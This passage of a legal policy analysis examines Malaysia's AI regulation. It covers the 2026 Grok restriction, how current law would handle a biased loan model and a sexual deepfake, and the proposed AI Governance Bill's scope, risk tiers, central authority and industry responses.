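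The MCMC can also order blocks that affect unlicensed tools. If a user reports content elsewhere online and the MCMC agrees that it is harmful, the MCMC must order network providers to block access to it. Such an order could block a website that displays abusive AI images in a public gallery. It is less useful against a tool that shows each image only to the person who requested it, since there may be nothing public to block. It also doesn't require the operator to make the tool safer.

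The restriction of Grok in January 2026 relied at least partly on older law. The MCMC sent notices to X Corp. and xAI, the companies behind the platform and the chatbot, on 3 and 8 January. It demanded safeguards against AI content that might violate Malaysian laws and cited section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, according to Bernama. That section makes it an offence to send obscene or menacing messages, among other content. X replied mainly by describing how users could report content. The MCMC considered this inadequate because the risks came from the tool's design and operation.

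The MCMC restricted access to Grok on 11 January, calling this a "preventive and proportionate measure" while legal processes continued, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. It lifted the restriction on 23 January, two days after a meeting with X about safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Communications and Multimedia Commission lifted temporary restriction on access to Grok application*.

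It is less clear which legal power the MCMC used for the block, since section 233 concerns content rather than access. The Online Safety Act had been in force for only ten days, and its blocking power does not fit the case well. The process starts with a user's report and leads to the permanent removal of particular content, whereas the MCMC temporarily shut off a whole tool because of how it worked. However, the Act preserves the MCMC's powers under the older statute.

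The Grok case complicates Gobind's account, because a regulator used existing law to demand a safer design, which is the kind of prevention he assigns to the Bill. But the regulator gained its leverage by blocking Grok for every user in Malaysia, including people who had done nothing wrong.

### A wrongly refused loan

Suppose a lender's AI model rejects an applicant who could easily repay, because it has learned to associate her neighbourhood with default. HHQ gives a similar example. Under the AIGE, the lender should explain the decision and let her speak to a person, but no authority can force the lender to do either.

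The PDPA gives the applicant some enforceable rights. As the data controller, the lender must tell her how it uses her data and generally needs her consent. The guideline adds that the notice should cover automated decisions. She can also ask to see her data and have errors corrected. That would help if the lender had recorded her income wrongly, but it probably would not help here, because her address is correct and the mistake is in what the model infers from it. Withdrawing her consent would probably just end the application.

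She can complain to the Commissioner, who can investigate, inspect the lender and order it to take specific steps, according to Recording Law. If the lender had not given proper notice, the Commissioner could force it to change its practices, and a court could fine it. But the PDPA gives no clear basis for making the lender reconsider the loan, and the 2024 amendments added no right to compensation. She would have to look elsewhere for a claim, such as under contract law or the rules for financial institutions.

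The company that built the model may have even fewer duties to her. If it runs the system for the lender, it is a data processor and must keep her data secure. If it only sold the software and never handles her data, it has no duty to her under the PDPA. The Online Safety Act does not apply because the harm does not come from online content.

### A sexual deepfake on a platform

Suppose a man uses AI to make a sexual image of a woman he works with and posts it publicly on a large, licensed social media platform. She is much more likely to get a remedy than the loan applicant, at least if she mainly wants the image taken down.

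She can report it to the platform, which must acknowledge and assess her report. The image would probably count as obscene or indecent content, or possibly as harassment, but not as priority content, so the platform could leave it up while it decided. She can also go straight to the MCMC. If the MCMC finds the image harmful, it must order the platform to remove it permanently, and the platform risks prosecution if it refuses. She can appeal to a tribunal if the MCMC decides the image is not harmful.

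The rules are stricter if the victim is under 18, because the image would then probably be child sexual abuse material, as in the Johor school case. Once the platform agreed that the image was in this category, it would have to hide it immediately. If the man had instead sent the image to a few friends in a private chat, the Online Safety Act would not apply, whatever the victim's age.

The Act places no duties on the man himself. Police could investigate him under the Communications and Multimedia Act or the Penal Code, and prosecutors would decide whether to charge him. The PDPA probably does not apply to him, since he was not engaged in a commercial transaction. If he had sold the image, she could argue that the PDPA applied, but prosecutors would still have more obvious charges.

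None of this would compensate her. The Online Safety Act does not provide for compensation, and a platform that breaches its duties pays the penalty to the MCMC. She could sue the man if he can be identified and has money.

The maker of the AI tool is harder to hold responsible. The AIGE recommends that developers prevent malicious use, but compliance is voluntary. A commercial tool that processes her photograph might be a data controller under the PDPA, and she could argue that mapping her face onto another body creates biometric data, which would generally require her explicit consent. This argument is plausible, but the law is not settled, and a claim would be difficult to enforce against an operator abroad. If the tool is not part of a licensed platform, the Online Safety Act probably does not require its maker to block such requests.

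## The proposed AI Governance Bill and the disputes over it

The AI Governance Bill would be Malaysia's first AI law to cover every sector, and it would turn some of the AIGE's recommendations into legal duties. The government does not appear to have published a draft. Public information about the bill comes from ministers and from the consultation paper that the National AI Office (NAIO) issued in July 2026.

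### A slipping timetable

In November 2025, digital minister Gobind Singh Deo said the government was in the final phase of drafting the Bill, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill imminent* (2025). He hoped to present the framework by June 2026, which ProductNation's *Malaysia's AI Law Has a Twist Its Neighbours Skipped* (2026) describes as the deadline for reaching Cabinet. In February 2026, he still expected to table the Bill in Parliament that year, according to Bernama's *Digital Ministry Drafting AI Governance Bill To Combat Deepfakes* (2026).

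Yet when NAIO consulted the public in July, BSA (2026), a trade association for business software companies, praised it for doing so "at the pre-drafting stage". Either the work was less advanced in November than Gobind had suggested, or NAIO had returned to basic questions. Submission to Cabinet had apparently been delayed too. In late July, *Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026) still listed it as a future step, with formal drafting to follow from August to October. The paper is by Access Partnership, a consultancy that advises companies the Bill would affect.

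In September Gobind said the Bill would be tabled by the first quarter of 2027 at the latest. On 28 October he told Parliament that it was still being drafted, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. He spoke about the Bill in Parliament again on 24 November, but the government does not appear to have tabled it by early December.

Ministers' arguments about legislation have also changed since 2024, when science minister Chang Lih Kang called existing laws adequate. Communications minister Fahmi Fadzil said in July 2026 that AI was advancing faster than existing laws, according to The Star's *Bill to govern AI being drafted by Digital Ministry, says Fahmi* (2026). In The Star's *Aiming for AI accountability* (2026), Gobind called for a new understanding of the "duty of care", the legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing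 harm.

### Scope and exemptions

Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), a law firm that advises affected companies, summarises the consultation paper in detail. The Bill would apply to AI systems designed, developed, used or put on the market in Malaysia, and to any system used by a deployer established in Malaysia, wherever the hardware is. For example, it would cover a Penang hospital's use of a rented diagnostic tool that runs on servers in Singapore.

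A developer is whoever materially shapes what a system can do, and a deployer is whoever puts it to use and decides where and how it runs. One organisation can be both, as a bank would be if it bought a credit-scoring model and retrained it on its own customers' data.

Ainuddin Wahid Abdul Wahab, a cybersecurity professor at Universiti Malaya, complained in The Star's *Evolving AI could outpace regulation, warn experts* (2026) that the Bill does not account for how quickly AI changes after deployment, through fine-tuning and third-party plug-ins. The consultation paper partly addresses this by covering a system's whole life and counting anyone who modifies a system after deployment as a developer. It remains unclear how often somebody would have to reassess a system that its supplier updates every month.

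The Bill would exempt personal use and systems used solely for national defence or security. Unlike the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA), it apparently has no general exemption for government. In its *Request for Proposal (RFP)* for consultants to help develop the Bill, the government agency MyDIGITAL asked for a law that was practical for both the public and private sectors. According to Access Partnership, the consultation paper mentions welfare decisions as a likely high-risk use. The Bill might therefore give some protection to welfare applicants wrongly rejected by an agency's software, but whether it binds public bodies will depend on the final text.

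Ainuddin accepts that security exemptions are common worldwide but warns that a loosely defined one could shield surveillance tools and facial recognition from oversight, according to CSNET's *Prof. Ainuddin in The Star* (2026), a summary by his research centre. The word "solely" offers some protection, since a camera network that also issued parking fines would not be exempt. But the government could still argue that crime-prediction software, one of the uses that most worry civil society groups, is purely a security system.

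### Principles, harms and risk tiers

Developers and deployers would have to show "due regard" for five principles: human dignity, transparency and explainability, accountability, safety and security, and responsible data governance. Rahmat Lim & Partners explains that due regard means actively applying the principles in proportion to a system's nature, context and potential impact. This is more than the AIGE can require, but developers and deployers would not have to achieve any particular result. For example, a lender might well comply if it thought seriously about how to explain its decisions and settled on a short standard letter.

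The rest of the scheme depends on four harms: death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of a fundamental liberty under the Federal Constitution, and contravention of any written law. An assessment of a system's risk would consider how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, how many people it would affect, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. There are three tiers, with consequences that Baker McKenzie, another law firm that advises affected companies, sets out:

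| Tier | Which systems | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unacceptable risk | Developed or deployed with intent to cause harm | Outright ban |
| 2. High risk | No intent to harm, but a risk of harm | Risk assessment, documentation, internal controls, human oversight, monitoring, mitigation |
| 3. Low risk | No foreseeable material harm | Due regard for the principles, good practice, lighter compliance |

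The fourth harm could make the high-risk tier very large, because almost any chatbot might contravene a written law, for example by reproducing a copyrighted text. BSA complains that the category could treat a breach of the rules on how government bodies buy office supplies like a breach of laws against bodily harm. It wants NAIO to remove the category or narrow it substantially. Considering likelihood and severity would presumably exclude trivial cases, but companies cannot tell from the published proposals which cases would count.

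### What would be binding

Four parts of the scheme look binding: the ban on tier 1 systems, the stronger obligations in tier 2, due regard for the principles, and incident reporting. The new Central AI Authority could make other requirements mandatory or voluntary depending on the risk tier, and could write them for a class of AI systems, a sector or a particular use. Low-risk systems would therefore probably stay under voluntary guidelines like the AIGE, apart from the duty to have due regard for the principles.

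An AI incident would include any failure, weakness, misuse or unexpected effect that causes or could cause harm. For example, if a hospital's triage software ranked a heart attack as non-urgent and a nurse noticed in time, the hospital or the developer would have to report it. The Authority would collect the reports and oversee investigations. Members of the public could also complain to it.

BSA objects that the reporting duty seems to apply to every tier, with no threshold for what to report and no deadline. BSA would limit mandatory reporting to high-risk uses and put the duty on one party, usually the deployer. Limiting it to high-risk uses seems sensible, because minor software faults are very common. But putting the duty on one party would lose useful information, because a developer with fifty hospitals as customers can notice a pattern of errors that no single hospital would see.

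The two law firms and BSA do not mention the size of any fine or the length of any prison term. Gobind said in February that enforcement action could follow where negligence allowed people to misuse AI for fraud or threaten national security, but he did not specify the action. The Authority could compel companies to produce records and direct them to reduce risks, but the effect of these powers will depend on the penalty for refusing.

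The proposals also contain little on compensation. "Effective redress" is part of the accountability principle, according to BSA, but the Medical Protection Society's *Proposed AI Governance Bill a vital step, but more clarity needed* points out that the proposed Bill does not cover how legal liability should work when AI contributes to harm. The society, which supports healthcare professionals, wants developers, deployers and users to share liability so that it does not fall automatically on the clinician, which would benefit its members. Injured patients also need to know whom to sue, and lawyers asked for clarity on this after the Johor school case in 2025.

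Much of the detail of the Bill would come later, in regulations, codes, standards and guidelines. This addresses MOSTI's worry that statutes are hard to adapt to new technology, but Parliament could also pass the Bill without knowing much about what companies would have to do.

### What has changed since the AIGE

Fairness and inclusiveness were separate principles in the AIGE, and neither is among the Bill's five. The Bill mentions fairness mainly as a reason for good data governance, since poor data can make a system unfair. But a model trained on accurate and lawfully obtained data can still discriminate. The human dignity principle may help a little, because under it AI should not reduce people to data points or put important decisions beyond human review.

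The Bill would not make fairness a separate principle, even though the case for enforceable rules is strongest for bias testing. Fairness is easier to enforce than inclusiveness, which NAIO could reasonably argue is too vague, because a regulator can check whether a firm has tested its recruitment software for bias.

The AIGE reproduced the European Union's approach, which prohibits specific uses such as social scoring. The Bill's ban instead depends on whether harm is intended. A public agency that scored citizens to reward good behaviour would presumably not intend harm, so its system would not be banned, though it might still be high-risk.

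BSA wants to delete the top tier, arguing that the Penal Code already covers people who intend harm, whatever tool they use. If the tier stays, BSA wants a closed list of prohibited practices. A list would be easier to apply, because companies could check their products against it and regulators would not have to prove anyone's state of mind, but someone would have to update it whenever a new abuse appeared. BSA also wants a guarantee that makers of general-purpose systems would not face sanctions for a third party's misuse. That seems necessary, since on a literal reading one fraudster could turn an ordinary chatbot into a banned system by deploying it with intent to cause harm.

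### The refused loan and the deepfake

Suppose again that a lender's model rejects a creditworthy applicant because it associates her neighbourhood with default. Nobody has been killed or injured. It is also hard to argue that a private lender's refusal deprives her of a fundamental liberty, since constitutional rights mainly protect people from the state.

The remaining harm is contravention of a written law. It would apply if the lender never told her how it would use her data, because that breaches the PDPA. If the lender gave her proper notice and then treated her unfairly, it may have broken no law, and on this reading none of the four harms would cover the unfair decision. Ainuddin has the same worry about bias in recruitment software.

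But the list may be open. Rahmat Lim & Partners calls it "non-exhaustive", a baseline the government could add to. The high-risk examples in the consultation paper support this, because they include employment and welfare decisions, where mistakes usually cost people money rather than injure them. According to Xinhua, Gobind also told Parliament in November that the government was considering the risk of children becoming emotionally dependent on AI companions, a risk that fits none of the four categories. An unfair loan refusal could therefore count eventually, but neither the lender nor the applicant can rely on that yet.

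BSA, the software industry group, suggests defining high-risk systems as those that make consequential decisions about people, including denying credit. This definition would give her a clearer answer and more reliable protection than the government's proposal.

Even if the model counted as low-risk, the lender would need to have due regard for transparency and human review. She could complain to the Authority, which might investigate and recommend changes. None of the published proposals would give her a right to a new decision or to compensation.

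In the deepfake example, a man who makes a sexual image of a colleague might claim the exemption for personal use, although the claim would be weaker if he posted the image publicly. Whether the exemption applies hardly matters, because prosecutors can use existing criminal law against him. The government is also drafting a Cyber Crime Bill with provisions on malicious deepfakes.

The AI Governance Bill matters more for the maker of the tool. An app made to undress people in photographs might fall under the ban if its maker intends users to break the law. A general image generator would more likely be classed as high-risk, and its developer would have to assess and reduce the danger of misuse. Grok's developer would probably have had this duty.

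Gobind said on 24 June that the government does not intend to regulate AI output or content directly, according to Bernama's *AI Governance Bill To Ensure Human, Organisational Accountability* (2026). In February he had said a legal framework was essential for regulating AI-generated content. These positions are compatible if the Bill governs how companies build and run AI tools while other laws deal with AI-generated images. A victim of such an image would then still rely on the Online Safety Act to have it removed.

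### Breadth and cost

Baker McKenzie describes the Bill as casting "a significantly broad and deep net", and Access Partnership warns that compliance could be onerous. Both sell advice to companies that would have to comply, so they have some incentive to emphasise the burden. But small firms do have reason to worry. A five-person company that adapts a language model built abroad for Malaysian clinics would count as a developer under the Bill, like the company that trained the model, although it knows far less about how the model works.

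BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, makes a similar point about the definition. It wants to limit developers' duties to firms that design a system for high-risk use or substantially modify one. A customer that put an ordinary tool to a high-risk use would be responsible for it. This would shift work from BSA's members to the Malaysian banks and hospitals that buy from them. Customers know best how they use a tool, but only the vendor knows how it trained and tested the model, so a fair division would at least require vendors to share that information.

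The government has responded to concerns about cost by saying that obligations would be proportionate to risk and that firms could test AI systems in a supervised environment called a sandbox. Baker McKenzie explains that start-ups could experiment there without immediately having to meet every requirement, which may be particularly useful for small businesses. The sandbox would not help them much after launch, when the normal rules would apply. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of compliance costs.

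Foreign companies would face the same duties as local ones. Exempting them would put Malaysian competitors at a disadvantage and leave out many of the most widely used AI systems. The lack of clear rules also hurts foreign companies. In The Star's *AI Bill to iron out usage* (2026), the technology lawyer Thulasy Suppiah argued that a clear law would let companies invest without fear of sudden bans or inconsistent enforcement. The article appeared less than a week after Malaysia lifted its block on Grok.

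### The central authority and the sector regulators

The Central AI Authority would maintain the risk framework and support testing, investigate incidents and enforce the rules, and help organisations adopt AI through guidance, training and sandboxes. The law firms do not mention who would appoint its leaders or whether it would answer to the digital minister. In 2025, the Sinar Project called for an independent oversight body.

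Combining these jobs could cause trouble, because an authority that had trained a ministry's staff and helped test its software might be reluctant to declare that software unsafe. The best argument for combining them is probably that a single body can share scarce technical experts between all three tasks. That justifies having one agency, but not putting it under a minister whose own department promotes AI. NAIO asked respondents what additional safeguards the Authority would need, so it may not have decided. BSA concentrated on protecting companies in its submission, and asked for strict confidentiality when the Authority obtains technical information such as source code.

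The Authority could also appoint existing regulators as "sectoral leads" and delegate powers to them. In the loan applicant's case, the obvious lead would be the central bank, Bank Negara Malaysia, which has issued a discussion paper on AI in finance, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Bank Negara Malaysia Issues Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. Access Partnership fears that different leads would impose inconsistent rules. NAIO accepts that fragmentation is a risk but blames the present system for it, and says the five principles would reduce it by giving every sector the same baseline.

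BSA is more concerned about duplication. If a bank's chatbot leaked customer records, the bank might have to report the leak under the PDPA, the Cyber Security Act, Bank Negara's rules and the new Bill, each with its own criteria and deadline. BSA proposes that one report satisfy all of them. Gobind told Parliament in November that the Bill's mechanisms would be integrated with existing sectoral channels, in coordination with the ministries for health and for women, family and community development. That is close to what BSA wants, but the law does not yet guarantee it.

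### Three weeks to respond

The public consultation ran from 10 to 31 July. Three weeks is a short time to respond to a law covering the whole economy, especially for volunteer groups and small firms without lawyers. Access Partnership lists a closed-door consultation with industry in June, so some companies could comment earlier. BSA and the Medical Protection Society have published their views, but the Malaysian Bar and Malaysian civil society groups do not appear to have published submissions.

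In the government's defence, it asked for comments before drafting the bill, when changes are easiest to make, and anyone could respond on any part of the paper. BSA welcomed this, but wants another consultation on the draft before the government tables it, and a transition of at least 12 to 18 months once the detailed rules are out. A second consultation would help everyone, though the longer transition would mainly benefit companies.

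The delay to 2027 leaves some time for one. The government has also expanded its proposals since July. In October the ministry said that developers of chatbots for children would have to build in filters against harmful content and carry out regular risk assessments, according to The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026). In November Gobind said the government was also developing crisis protocols and mandatory response mechanisms for high-risk AI. Both announcements came after the consultation had closed.
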